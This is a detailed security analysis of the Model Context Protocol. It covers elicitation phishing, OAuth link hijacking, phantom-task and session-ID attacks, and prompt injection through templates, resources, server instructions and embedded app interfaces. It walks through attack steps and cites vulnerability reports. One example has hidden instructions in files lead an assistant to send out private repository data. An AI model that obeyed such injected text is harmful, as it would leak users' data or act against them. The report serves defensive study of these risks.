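The server uses `message` to tell the user why it needs the information. The client turns the schema into a form, in this case probably a text box, a menu and a tick box. The server also writes the form's labels.

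Under the Model Context Protocol's current elicitation rules, a form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and choices from a list, but there is no field type for passwords. The server can require a text field to hold an email address, a web address, a date or a date with a time. Fields can't be nested, which makes forms easier for clients to display.

Any field can have a default value, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in before the user sees the form. In the example, a user who types a name and presses "Submit" also agrees to Frankfurt and daily backups.

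The client returns one of three answers. "Accept" means the user submitted the form, and the client attaches the data. "Decline" means the user explicitly refused, and "cancel" means they closed the form without choosing. The specification suggests that a server might offer an alternative after a refusal and ask again later after a cancellation.

### URL mode

Anything the user types into a form passes through the client, which might store it in a log. According to *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide by the web hosting company Vercel, the input also passes through the model's context, although the protocol doesn't require this.

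In *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed a second mode to keep secrets out of the client. They argued that without a standard alternative, servers would resort to insecure workarounds such as asking for API keys in forms. Their proposal, SEP-1036, became part of revision 2025-11-25.

In URL mode, the server sends a message and a link. The client shows the link to the user and, if they agree, opens it in a browser. The user then deals directly with the web page, where they might enter an API key, pay for something or let the server use their account with another company.

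In the last case, the user typically signs in on the other company's website and approves the access. That company then issues a token, a credential that the server can use in place of the user's password. Barbettini and Dawson considered having the client get the token and pass it to the server, but the protocol's security rules forbid servers from relying on tokens passed along this way. The two also didn't want to make every client meet the payment industry's security standards.

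The client returns "accept", with no data, when the user agrees to open the link. The user may not have finished or even started the task at that point, and some will close a payment page without paying. The client learns the outcome by repeating the tool call, not from the page. The server then checks whether the task is complete and either returns the result or asks again. Revision 2025-11-25 also let servers notify the client when the task was complete, but the current revision removed this notification.

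URL mode hides secrets from the client but not necessarily from the server. In the specification's example, the user enters an API key on a page run by the server's operator, and the server stores the key. The user has to trust that operator even when everyone follows the specification.

Agent Client Protocol (2026), the project behind a separate standard for connecting coding agents to editors, stabilised a similar two-mode design in July 2026.

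### Which rules bind a malicious server?

The table lists the main rules in revision 2026-07-28 by who has to follow them.

| Who | Rule | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Don't request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials in a form | MUST NOT |
| Server | Use URL mode to collect such secrets | MUST |
| Server | Don't put credentials or personal information about the user in a link | MUST NOT |
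| Server | Don't send a link that gives access to a protected resource without signing in | MUST NOT |
| Server | Don't put clickable links in a form | SHOULD NOT |
| Server | Use encrypted HTTPS links, except during development | SHOULD |
| Client | Make clear which server is asking | MUST |
| Client | Offer clear ways to decline and cancel | MUST |
| Client | Let the user review and change form answers before sending them | MUST |
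| Client | Show the full link and get consent before opening it | MUST |
| Client | Don't fetch the page or information about it in advance | MUST NOT |
| Client | Open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it | MUST |
| Client | Highlight the link's domain and warn about suspicious addresses | SHOULD |
| Client | Don't make links in a form clickable | SHOULD NOT |

A malicious server can break every rule in the first six rows. The client's rules still apply if the client's developers implemented them. Some client rules have become stricter. In revision 2025-06-18, the first with elicitation, the Model Context Protocol only recommended that applications name the server, let users review their answers and offer a way to decline.

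The rules for servers can still help a client spot an attack. An honest server shouldn't put links in a form, so the client can leave any links there unclickable without breaking honest forms. Barbettini and Dawson gave this reason for keeping links out of form mode, and the specification includes a matching rule for clients.

The ban on asking for passwords has no such counterpart. Clients SHOULD check that answers match the schema, but a password is a valid answer to a text field. A client could also block forms containing words such as "password" or "API key", but an attacker could get around that filter by choosing a different label.

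### A form that asks for a password

Suppose a malicious calendar server is designed to steal a user's work password. It sends a form with one text field labelled "Workspace code" and a message saying that this is what the user enters to sign in each morning.

The server has already broken the ban on requesting secrets, but the ban does not block the request. The client can reject the request if it has not declared support for form mode. Otherwise, it displays the form.

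The client now has to show which server sent the request. This could make the user suspicious if, for example, a request about signing in comes from a calendar tool. But the elicitation rules don't say which name the client should display. If the client uses the name the server reports for itself, an attacker can pick a reassuring one, such as the user's employer. The name under which the user added the server would be harder to fake.

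The password will probably appear as ordinary text as the user types, because the server cannot request a field that hides it. A careful user might notice this difference from a normal sign-in page.

The user can then review the answer, change it or decline, but these options only help someone who has become suspicious. A user who believes the label will see the text they intended to send. Once they press "Submit", the server has the password and can return a normal list of meetings.

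The specification never requires the client to recognise that the field is for a password. The rules that could stop this attack all depend on the user noticing it.

### A link to a lookalike domain

The calendar server could also try to steal the user's email password. Suppose the real email service is at `mailbox.example`. The attacker registers `rnailbox.example`, where "rn" looks like "m", and puts a copy of the service's sign-in page there.

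1. **The server sends the link.** Its message asks the user to connect their email account. The rules for servers don't require the link to lead to the company named in the message. Using HTTPS wouldn't expose the fake either, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for a domain they own.

2. **The client receives the link.** It must not fetch the page yet. This prevents the server from making the client contact an address, perhaps one inside the user's own network, before the user has agreed. It also prevents the client from inspecting the page for signs of a fake, although it could still compare the domain with a list of known phishing sites.

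3. **The client asks for consent.** It must show the full link, which gives the user the best chance to stop the attack. Highlighting the domain would help more if the attacker used an address such as `mailbox.example.signin.test`, where the familiar name comes before the real domain, `signin.test`. The specification also recommends a warning for Punycode, an encoding for domain names with characters outside the basic Latin alphabet. This can reveal a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. But `rnailbox.example` contains only ordinary letters and would not trigger that warning.

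4. **The browser opens the page.** The client must use a browser view that keeps the page's contents from the client and the model. On iPhones, for example, the specification approves of Apple's SFSafariViewController and rejects WKWebView, which would let the app inspect the page. This protects the user's password from the client, but the attacker runs the page and receives it anyway. It also means the model can't read the page and warn the user. A password manager might still help by refusing to fill in the password on an unfamiliar domain.

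5. **The client repeats the tool call.** It tells the server only that the user agreed to open the link. The server can claim that the email account is now connected and return a plausible result.

Vercel acknowledges that lookalike domains remain a phishing risk, but argues that URL mode is worthwhile because it keeps the password out of the client and the model. That gives some protection against leaks, but does little for a user who enters their password on a lookalike site.

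A malicious server may not need a lookalike domain, because it can ask users to enter an API key on a page at its own address, as legitimate servers can. The link would show the server's real domain and comply with every display rule in the table, so the user would have to work out that the operator intends to misuse the key.

### What the rules leave open

The first revision with elicitation banned requests for "sensitive information" in general. The current text defines the term as secrets and credentials that "grant access or authorize transactions". A server may ask for names, email addresses and usernames in a form, and the user can decide whether to provide them. Allowing this is reasonable because a booking tool often needs a name and an email address, but an attacker could use the same details to write a more convincing phishing email.

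In a harder case from *When MCP Servers Attack*, a restaurant-booking tool shows a form for a "free meal" lottery and asks for the user's government ID number to claim the prize. An ID number alone doesn't normally let someone sign in or approve a payment, so the current ban may not cover it, even though it could be used for identity fraud.

Default values are another risk because the server chooses them. A malicious server could tick a box that shares the user's data or preselect the most expensive plan, and a user who submits the form without reading it would accept those choices. The Model Context Protocol's proposal that extended defaults to all simple fields lets clients without support for defaults ignore them, so a client can leave every field blank and still comply with the protocol.

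Besides pre-filling a form for the user to check, some software can supply the server's defaults for fields the user leaves out. The official TypeScript library has an optional setting that does this, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. If a user leaves a field blank on purpose, the library may still send the server's preferred answer.

mcp-use's *Elicitation*, a guide to a library for building clients, includes sample code that accepts links and forms without asking the user. The code prints a link's address and immediately returns "accept", and it accepts a form with the server's defaults. If a form had a field for permission to delete data, with "yes" as the default, a client using this code would approve the deletion. The library also has functions for declining, cancelling and sending the user's own answers, so a developer could easily replace this behaviour.

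The server also writes the explanation that the user reads. Clients SHOULD make clear what information the server wants and why, but the server is usually their only source for the reason. The client's interface may make that explanation more believable. In July 2025, den.dev's *Stop Guessing* showed an early version of elicitation in the code editor Visual Studio Code, which displayed a server's questions in the same style of prompt as the editor's own commands. This is convenient, but it could make a malicious server's question look as if it came from the editor.

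The elicitation rules set no limit on how often a server can ask. Barbettini and Dawson proposed that servers limit their own requests, but a malicious server could ignore this and respond to each refusal with another form until the user gave in or abandoned the tool call.

### Evidence from real clients

The two attacks above follow from the rules, but there appears to be no published study of how often users give secrets to a malicious server through elicitation, or of whether naming the server and highlighting the domain helps them refuse.

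*When MCP Servers Attack* comes close to testing this. The researchers tested one malicious server for each of twelve attack categories in Claude Desktop, Cursor and a custom host. They listed elicitation abuse under attacks through a tool's code, a category that succeeded in every trial. But they attributed this to hosts letting extra malicious code run undetected, and they gave no separate result for elicitation. The result therefore doesn't show that users would fill in the lottery form.

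In a related test of a different feature, the researchers used a prompt template that asked for unnecessary personal information, and Claude Desktop displayed the input form. They noted that the harm would depend on the user's awareness, which they didn't measure.

Belt's *MCP Phantom Task Injection* showed that a credential form could be sent through an otherwise trusted server, but the test client approved the form automatically in place of a real user.

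Clients also differ in how well they protect users from hostile servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven clients against four attacks that use poisoned tools and found success rates of up to 100% in some clients. Those attacks didn't use elicitation, so the results don't show how well the clients display forms and links. For example, a client could include a long link in full but leave the part that reveals the attacker's domain outside the visible part of its dialog.

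Stronger evidence shows that clients have handled links from servers unsafely. The known cases involve signing in to a server rather than elicitation, but in both, the client opens an address that the server chose. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* found such a flaw in use-mcp, a Cloudflare client library with more than 36,000 downloads a week. The library had the browser open whatever address the server supplied, without checking it. A malicious server could supply a `javascript:` address, which contains code instead of a website's location, and the browser would run that code.

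Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* traced another flaw to a common software component for opening links. On Windows, a specially written link could make the component run commands on the user's computer. The flaw affected the AI applications Cherry Studio and Gemini CLI, whose developers fixed it after Obsidian Security reported it.

In these attacks, opening the link is enough to cause harm, even if the user never types a password. Asking for consent first would help only if the user recognised the address as dangerous. A client can prevent the `javascript:` attack more reliably by refusing every link that doesn't use HTTPS. Barbettini and Dawson's proposal would have allowed only HTTPS links in URL mode. The current specification only recommends that servers use HTTPS, and it doesn't explicitly require clients to reject other links.

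## How can an honest server's request be turned against its user?

An outsider can sometimes attack a user with a link or form from an honest server. The server's familiar name and genuine domain make the request more convincing than one from a malicious server.

### Alice's link and Bob's account

OAuth is a common standard for the step in URL mode where a user approves a server's access to their account with another company.

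Suppose Alice and Bob both use an honest planning server that can read files its users keep with a storage company. Alice wants Bob's files. In its elicitation rules, Model Context Protocol describes how she could get them:

1. Alice asks her assistant for something that requires her stored files. The planning server has no token for her yet.
2. The server creates a link to the storage company's approval page and records that it belongs to Alice's request.
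3. Alice's client shows her the link and asks whether to open it.
4. Alice copies the link and sends it to Bob, perhaps with a note that he needs to reconnect his files.
5. Bob opens the link, signs in to the storage company and approves the planning server's access.
6. The storage company sends Bob's browser back to the planning server with a code, which the server exchanges for a token.
7. The server matches the token to Alice's request and stores it under her identity.

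When Alice next asks for her files, the server fetches Bob's. The specification calls this an account takeover, but Alice gets only the access that Bob approved, and only through the server's tools. The rules forbid the server from passing Bob's token to her client. She could still do serious damage if one of those tools can delete or share files.

Bob has little chance of noticing. The client must name the server and show the full link, but this doesn't help him because the client is Alice's. He also signs in on a genuine site, so checking the domain doesn't protect him, and neither does a passkey, a sign-in method that works only on the real site. Both defenses also fail in a related attack described in *Weaponize the MCP*, by the security blogger hi120ki, in which the attacker registers their own app with the storage company. The user in that attack might spot an unfamiliar app name on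 the approval page, whereas Bob sees the name of a server he already uses.

### The connect page

To prevent this attack, the specification requires the server to ensure that the person who triggered the request is the one who completes it. In the specification's example, the link leads to a "connect" page on the server's own site instead of the storage company's approval page.

The credential Alice's client sent with the tool call identifies her to the server. When someone opens the connect page, the server reads the login cookie from their browser and compares that user ID with Alice's. If Alice opens the page, the IDs match and the server forwards her to the storage company. If Bob opens it, the IDs differ and the server can stop. If Bob isn't logged in, the server has to identify him before it continues.

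A direct link to the storage company skips this comparison. The storage company receives a valid request from a server it knows, and a real customer approves it. It has no record of the planning server's users, so it can't tell that the link was meant for Alice. The planning server has no contact with Bob's browser until he has approved the access, and the browser then returns a valid identifier for Alice's request.

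A check on the connect page alone is not enough, because Alice could open the page herself, pass the check and copy the address of the approval page the server forwards her to. She could then send that address to Bob.

The specification's example leaves the remaining steps to "a normal OAuth flow", which can prevent this attack with a random value called `state`. The server includes this value in the address of the approval page and checks it when the browser returns. Model Context Protocol's security guide describes the check for proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to another company's service. The server ties the value to a cookie in the browser and rejects the approval unless the returning browser has the matching cookie. The value works only once and expires after a short time, such as ten minutes. Bob's browser wouldn't have Alice's cookie, so the server would reject his approval.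 A server that checked the value only against its own database would find a valid entry for Alice and store Bob's token under her identity.

Revision 2025-11-25 supplied an identifier with each link request. According to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* (2026), the documentation for the C# and Go libraries showed developers using it as the `state` value. Revision 2026-07-28 removed the identifier, so servers now have to create their own. Servers that need an identifier across retries should put it in `requestState`, a string that the client returns when it repeats a request, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026). That string needs its own protection against editing.

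The identity check must also work when the attacker edits the link. Suppose the link contains a request number and Alice's username, and the connect page compares that username with the login cookie. Alice could replace her username with Bob's but keep the request number. Bob would pass the check, but the server would still store his token for Alice because the request number is hers. The server should instead use the request number to look up the username in its own records.

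Servers MUST bind a request to the client as well as the user. The security guide describes an attack on proxy servers that don't check the client. A vulnerable proxy uses one identity at the storage company for all its clients. Bob has approved the proxy before, so the storage company has stored a cookie in his browser recording his approval. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, using their own return address, and sends Bob a link. When he opens it, the storage company finds the cookie and skips the approval page. The proxy then sends the attacker a code that gives them access as Bob. To prevent this, the proxy must ask Bob to approve each client separately and show him its name and return address.

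### A form sent to somebody else

Alice has to persuade Bob to open a link that comes from outside his assistant. But in 2026 the security researcher Felix Billières, who publishes as Elliot Belt, showed how an outsider could make a request appear inside the victim's client.

The attack uses two features of revision 2025-11-25. A server reached over the web could give each client a *session ID*, which the client attached to its later requests and the server used to route messages to the right client. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) describes the second feature, an experimental one that the revision introduced for long-running jobs. With a *task*, a client could start a job and collect the result later, and the server could pause the job to ask the user for input.

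The attacker first needs the victim's session ID, which might leak through proxy logs, monitoring tools or a malicious browser extension. The attacker then sends the server one request with this ID to start a task that needs a password. The server pauses the task and sends a form to the victim over the session's open connection. If the victim fills in the form, the attacker can use the same session ID to collect the result, including the password. Belt calls this a "phantom task" because the victim never started it.

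The attack also has a URL mode version. The victim approves access to an outside account, and the server attaches the token to the attacker's task, which puts the victim in Bob's position.

Belt built a small server, a victim client and an attacker's command to demonstrate the form version. The server had no authentication, so anyone with the session ID could act in that session. The client printed its session ID to simulate a leak and automatically approved the form, as if the user suspected nothing. The form arrived about two seconds after the attacker's request.

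This shows that a server built this way can send a form to the wrong person, but not how often session IDs leak or how many people would enter a password in an unexpected form. The attacker also needs a tool that includes the user's input in its result. A tool that used the password to connect and returned only "connected" would not reveal it.

Belt reported the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative". Anthropic replied that the server in the scenario violated existing rules, which prohibit servers from requesting passwords in forms and require them to bind sessions to users and limit tasks to authorised callers. Belt agreed that a fully compliant server would block each step. Anthropic still passed the finding to the protocol's maintainers and acknowledged that the specification should be clearer about the authentication requirements for elicitation and tasks.

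The protocol permits servers without authentication, and the reply is less reassuring for them because they have no verified user to bind a session to. Even if they follow the ban on password forms, a phantom task could still prompt the victim for an email address or for permission to delete data.

### Guessed and stolen session IDs

An attacker may not need a leaked session ID if the server's IDs are predictable. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes such a flaw in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP support to a C++ web framework. It used each session's memory address as the session ID. Computers often reuse memory addresses, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, record their IDs and wait for the server to assign one of them to another user.

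The attacker could then send requests under that ID, and the server would send the responses to the victim's client. Most clients accept only a response whose number matches one of their own requests. But many number their requests in order, so the attacker could try low numbers until one matched. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude for an image-processing package. Claude recommended the attacker's package and dropped the server's genuine response.

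JFrog's attack sends the victim a false answer, while Belt's collects information from the victim. The two attacks also need different fixes. Random session IDs would keep an attacker from guessing a valid ID, but not from using one found in a log.

Belt's test server had no authentication, but a flaw in the official Python library also affected servers that used it. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, covers versions before 1.27.2. The library accepted a request with a known session ID even when its credential belonged to someone other than the session's owner. The attacker still had to obtain the ID, because the library generated it randomly.

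Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60667 · Pypi · Mcp* (2026) describes the fix. The library now records who created each session and answers anyone else as if the session didn't exist. But if many people use the same hosted assistant, the server has to provide each person's user ID. Otherwise, the library can't distinguish one person's requests from another's, because they all come from the same assistant.

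A second flaw could be exploited without a stolen session ID. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026), versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1 of the Python library let any connected client list other clients' tasks, read their results and cancel them. The flaw affected only servers that had switched on the library's experimental task support. OSV's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) describes a related problem in the official Ruby library before version 0.9.2. Someone with a valid session ID could hijack the victim's event stream, the connection that carries the server's messages.

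These flaws make Anthropic's reply less reassuring. A compliant server would block Belt's attack, but a server built with an official library could still lack the necessary checks.

### Binding requests to people

A link or session ID can end up with the wrong person, so the server can't rely on either to identify the user. It has to tie each request to the person whose action caused it. It can do this by recording the verified user when a tool call arrives, then checking that the same user opens the link, answers the form and collects the result.

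Revision 2026-07-28 ends protocol sessions and unprompted requests, which makes part of this easier, but it doesn't stop Alice, because she did make a request. The table shows what changed for an attacker when the server doesn't check the user's identity.

| Attacker's step | Revision 2025-11-25 | Revision 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Send Bob a link made for Alice | Works | Works |
| Use a stolen session ID | Works | No protocol sessions, but the server's own identifiers can carry the same risk |
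| Start a task that sends the victim a form | Works | The attacker receives the form |
| Read the result of someone else's task | Works with a stolen session ID or task ID | Works with a stolen task ID |

The phantom task attack no longer works in its original form. Tasks are now an official extension, and Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes how a client uses a task ID to ask for an update. If the task needs input, the server includes the form in its reply, so the form goes to the attacker who started the task rather than to the victim.

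An attacker who obtains the ID of a victim's task can cause harm if the server doesn't check who owns the task. For example, the task might have paused for the victim to confirm whether to delete some records. The attacker could answer "yes" while the victim was still deciding.

To prevent this, the proposal for the extension, *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), required servers to check on every task request that the client had permission to access the task. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) found that this requirement was missing from the extension's text when the new revision came out. Mindgard, an AI security company, thought the omission was accidental and reported it to the maintainers.

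The core specification tells servers to keep data from unauthorised parties. Mindgard reads this as a rule about whether a credential is valid for the server, not about which user owns a task. The wording is broad enough to cover ownership, but a developer could follow the extension's build guide without adding an ownership check. Mindgard analysed the text and did not report an attack on a working server.

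Servers that need to remember something between requests now create their own identifiers, such as a shopping cart number, and receive them back as tool inputs. The security guide forbids servers from accepting such an identifier as authentication. Servers SHOULD also store the data under both the verified user's ID and the identifier, so that a stolen cart number alone doesn't give access to it. Descope warns that developers may overlook the risk of stolen identifiers because they look like ordinary business data.

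The older attacks remain possible on connections that use revision 2025-11-25, even if the server also supports the new one. The web security company Akamai wrote that the update eliminates protocol-level session hijacking, but it does so only on connections that use the new revision. Operators who still support older clients should install the fixed libraries and also require authentication, because the Python library's session fix doesn't protect servers that accept requests without identifying the user.

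## What can server-supplied prompts, resources and interfaces do?

Elicitation depends on the user to answer a question or open a link. A server can also supply a message template, a document, a note to the model or a small web page inside the assistant, none of which needs an answer. The table shows how each one reaches the model or the screen.

| Material | Who chooses it | Must the user see its text first? | Where it goes |
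|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The user, usually from a menu | No | The conversation, as user or assistant messages |
| Resource | The user, the application or the model | No | Wherever the host puts it |
| Server instructions | The host | No | The system prompt, if the host adds them |
| Embedded interface | The model, by calling a tool that has one | No | The screen, and from there possibly the conversation |

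A host may still choose to show the text first.

### Prompt templates

Suppose a server offers a code-review template. A developer types a slash, picks "Request Code Review" from a menu and pastes in some code, which the client sends to the server. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026), the server fills in its template and returns a single message in the user role, which asks for a review and then repeats the code.

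The host can now add the message to the conversation, where the model reads it as if the developer had typed it.

The developer chose the template from its name and description. The list of templates also gives the inputs each one needs, but the server sends a template's messages only after the user picks it. Someone who checks the list before installing the server therefore can't read the messages, and the server could return different ones each time. Under revision 2026-07-28, a server's list must not vary from one connection to another, but the prompt rules set no such limit on the messages.

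The Model Context Protocol calls templates "user-controlled" because the user decides when to use them, not because the user writes them. A host could place the finished text in the input box for the user to read and edit, but the protocol doesn't require this or any other way of presenting templates.

A template is an effective way to deliver a prompt injection because the user asked for it, so the host has no reason to treat its arrival as suspicious. As with sampling prompts, a filter that looks for instructions won't help, and the messages have no separate role to show that the server wrote them. If a model gives more weight to the user's requests than to tool results, it also gives that extra weight to a hostile template. The server can also write an assistant message, for example one in which the model appears to have already agreed to share a file.

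The attacker's main difficulty is getting a user to pick the template. *When MCP Servers Attack* describes how a malicious server could make its template imitate one from a trusted server, so that users choose it by mistake. The paper also describes templates that request secrets through their input fields, run harmful code on the server or add hostile instructions to an otherwise useful prompt. For example, a code-review template might still give the developer a review, but also tell the model to open the project's settings file and pass its contents to one of the server's tools.

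Picking a template can also start an elicitation. Under the current revision, the server may answer the client's request for a template with "input required" and attach a form. The server can therefore question the user without the model calling a tool first.

A benign template can also carry hostile text. In the code-review example, the template inserts the developer's code directly into the user message, after the words "Please review". If a stranger wrote that code, a comment in it could contain instructions for the model, and these too would appear to come from the user.

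There is some evidence of weak templates on live servers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities. The confirmed findings included prompt template injection that could override a model's instructions. The tests sent requests to servers, so they show flaws in how the servers handle templates, but not how often an assistant would obey the injected text.

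The one security requirement in the prompt rules is that implementations MUST "carefully validate all prompt inputs and outputs" to prevent injection attacks and unauthorised access to resources. This applies to both clients and servers, but the rules don't explain how to validate a template. A client can check that a message has the right format, but can't reliably tell whether a sentence in it serves the user or an attacker.

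### Resources

A user deliberately picks a prompt template but may have no part in choosing a resource. Under the current revision, the host decides how to use resources. The Model Context Protocol's draft resource rules give examples in which the user could pick resources from a list or search for them, or the application could include them automatically, either by following fixed rules or by letting the model select.

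The client requests the chosen resource from the server, and the host puts the content into the model's context. The resource rules don't assign the content a role, so one host might attach it to the user's message while another might label it as outside data. The rules also don't require the host to show the content to the user before adding it to the context.

A server can influence what a client includes by attaching *annotations*, which are hints about how to use a resource. It can rate a resource's priority from 0 to 1, where 1 means "effectively required", and state whether the content is for the user, the assistant or both. A malicious server could give a hostile resource the highest priority and mark it as only for the assistant. A client that trusted both hints might give the text to the model without showing it to the user.

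Resources can also be images or other binary files. As *When MCP Servers Attack* points out, a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the software the host uses to open it, and such an attack wouldn't depend on the model.

A malicious prompt template and a legitimate resource that contains malicious content require different defences. The server's operator controls the template, so a user who suspects the operator can remove the server. The malicious content in a resource may come from a stranger who wrote one customer message or web page, and removing the server would also remove the legitimate content. The client has to treat such a resource as untrusted data even when it trusts the server.

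*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes this situation with a benign server and a poisoned website. The attacker hides instructions on a page that one of the server's tools reads. When the user calls the tool, the model receives the instructions and then calls other tools. A person checking the page would probably see nothing wrong, because the text is invisible. Here the text reaches the model in a tool result, but it would also reach the model if a host attached the same page as a resource.

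*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a similar attack from early 2025 that used files in public code repositories. A developer's assistant read one of the files, which contained instructions to send out data from private repositories through a second tool. The attacker needed no access to the private repositories because the assistant already had it.

Text in a resource could lead a model to send messages or delete records if the model is also able to do those things. A user might overlook this risk because the resource itself only lets the model read. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this pattern cross-primitive escalation in *Systematization of Knowledge*. The danger of attaching a resource therefore depends partly on which tools are available in the same conversation.

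Under the draft resource rules, servers MUST check resource addresses, encode binary data properly and prevent requests from reaching files outside the permitted folders. There SHOULD also be access controls for sensitive resources and permission checks before operations. These five rules protect the server's data from people who shouldn't read it. None of them deals with hostile text inside a resource that the user is allowed to read, so the host has to handle that problem.

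### Server instructions

A legitimate weather server might use its instructions to tell the model to look up a location's code before requesting a forecast. In a post, Model Context Protocol (2025) described instructions as information that the model should always read, whichever tool or prompt it is using. It warned developers to write them carefully because a host may put them in the system prompt, and noted that hosts use them in different ways.

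The user doesn't select these instructions and may never see them. If the host adds them to the system prompt, they can affect every later answer, including those unrelated to the server. A malicious weather server could tell the model to include the user's recent messages in each weather request, or to recommend a certain company whenever the user asks about travel. Hostile tool descriptions can also affect unrelated answers, because the model reads them in advance too. But the model may give more weight to instructions in the system prompt, because application developers normally put their own rules there.

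*Server Instructions in Practice* (2026), a guide on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, describes how the wording and delivery of server instructions changed in 2026. Up to revision 2025-11-25, the protocol described instructions as a "hint" that a client MAY add to the system prompt. They arrived in the opening handshake, so a client could not avoid receiving them. Under revision 2026-07-28, a client receives instructions only if it sends a discovery request.

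The new text also advises servers to focus their instructions on what helps the model use the server, and not to repeat their tool descriptions. A malicious operator can ignore this advice. The host decides whether to use the instructions, where to put them and whether to let the user read them.

### What researchers have measured

Few published results measure these features separately. Maloyan and Namiot's 47.8% success rate for hostile resources is one exception, but it comes from models released in 2024.

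*MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 types of attack, grouped by whether they target the client, the protocol, the server or the host. Each server-side attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. *MCPSecBench* attributes this to hidden misuse of tools, which avoids the wording that usually makes a model refuse. A hostile template works differently, so the figure doesn't show how often one would succeed.

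Attack taxonomies also focus on tools. Shen and colleagues divided the protocol into parts an attacker could target, and on the server side they listed tool definitions and resource content but not templates or instructions. They then kept only threats that somebody had already carried out, in a laboratory or in practice. This keeps the list realistic but would leave out any attack that nobody had tried yet.

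There appears to be no published attack success rate for server instructions. No one seems to have compared the effects of the same hostile sentence in a template, a resource and server instructions. The view that templates and instructions are especially dangerous is based on the authority that user messages and system prompts normally have.

### How an interface reaches the screen

The MCP Apps extension lets a server show charts, forms and dashboards inside the host. It is optional, and a host without it simply shows the tool's text result. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, the specification for the extension, use a weather dashboard as an example:

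1. The server offers a weather tool and attaches the address of an HTML page to it.
2. The model calls the tool.
3. The host fetches the page from the server and displays it in an *iframe*, a frame that holds one web page inside another.
4. The host sends the page the tool's inputs and result.
5. The page and the host exchange messages while the dashboard is open.

A user who asked only about the weather may not know that the tool has an interface. A host can fetch the interface's page in advance and inspect it for malicious code. But the page may load scripts from other domains that the server has declared, and the server's operator could change one of those scripts after the inspection. A host that checked only the page itself for changes would miss this.

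The host MUST run the interface in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that blocks its access to the host's page, cookies and stored data. If the host is a web page, it MUST also place a second frame with a different web origin between itself and the interface.

The host MUST block network connections to any domain that the server hasn't declared. If the server declares none, the interface can't make any external connections. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* presents this as a way to stop data from leaking to undeclared servers.

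The rule gives less protection against the server's own operator, who can declare a domain and receive data there. Hosts SHOULD warn users when an interface needs outside access, but don't have to refuse it. Even without a network connection, an interface can call a tool on its own server and pass it whatever the user has typed.

A server can also request access to the camera, microphone or location, or permission to write to the clipboard. The host may refuse any of these requests.

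### What an interface can send to the host

The table lists the main messages from an interface to the host and what the MCP Apps specification requires for approval.

| Message | Effect | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| `tools/call` | Runs a tool on the interface's own server | Host MAY require it |
| `resources/read` | Reads a resource from that server | Host MAY require it |
| `ui/message` | Adds a user message to the conversation | Host MAY require it |
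| `ui/update-model-context` | Gives the model information for later turns | No rule, but the host MAY show the update |
| `ui/open-link` | Opens a web address | No rule, but the host can refuse |
| `ui/request-display-mode` | Requests a full-screen or floating display | No rule, but the host can refuse |

The user therefore doesn't have to approve any of these messages unless the host's developers require it. When the extension launched, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed user consent among its layers of security, but only as something hosts "can require" for tool calls.

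An interface can call tools on its own server, but it can't directly call another server's. A server can reserve a tool for the interface, and the host MUST then keep that tool out of the model's list. This is sensible for something like a refresh button, but somebody who checked only the tools available to the model would overlook the reserved ones.

An interface might still reach other servers through the model. With `ui/message`, it can add text in the user role and start a new response. If the text were a request for a summary of the user's latest emails, the model might call a mail server's tool as if the user had written it. The host SHOULD preserve the user role, and the specification doesn't require the user to click anything first.

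An interface can also send these messages long after the tool call, for as long as it remains open. Under revision 2026-07-28, sampling and elicitation requests cannot arrive that late.

According to the launch post, an interface can "quietly update the model's context for later". This is useful if, for example, the user selects a city on a map and then asks a question about it. A malicious interface could supply an instruction instead. Each update replaces the previous one, so the interface could later swap the instruction for something harmless, and a user who then looked at the current context would not see the instruction.

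The server can also give the user and the model different information. A tool result may contain text for the model and separate data for the interface, and the host isn't meant to add the interface data to the model's context. A malicious travel server could show the user a refundable hotel room while giving the model the details of a non-refundable one. The user and the assistant might then agree on a booking without either detecting that the rooms were different.

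*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) studies how one ChatGPT app could poison the context of others. ChatGPT's apps build on MCP, and each app's interface runs in a sandboxed frame. Calls from the interface pass through a bridge to ChatGPT and then to the model. The frame keeps the interface's code apart from the host, but text that the interface sends can still enter a conversation that includes other apps. The paper also reports undocumented parameters in the running software, so a security review based only on OpenAI's documentation would be incomplete.

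### Scripts and phishing

An outsider may be able to attack users through an honest server's interface. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai warn in *The New MCP Specification* about *stored cross-site scripting*, an old problem on websites. The attacker uses a tool to save text containing a script, perhaps as a comment in a task tracker. When another user opens the tracker's interface, the script runs there.

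Zavodchik and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbox prevents the script from completely taking over the assistant. But they warn that the script could still display false information, ask for sensitive data through fake prompts, or send the attacker whatever is visible in the panel. They explain the risk but do not demonstrate it on a real app.

The extension's default rules would only partly contain such an attack. They allow scripts written directly into the page, including injected ones. They would block a direct connection to the attacker's domain, because an honest server wouldn't have declared that domain. The script would have to send the stolen data another way, such as by opening a link with the data in its address or using a tool to save the data where the attacker could read it. The server's developer can prevent the attack by encoding text from users so that the browser displays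 it instead of running it. Zavodchik and colleagues recommend this kind of output encoding.

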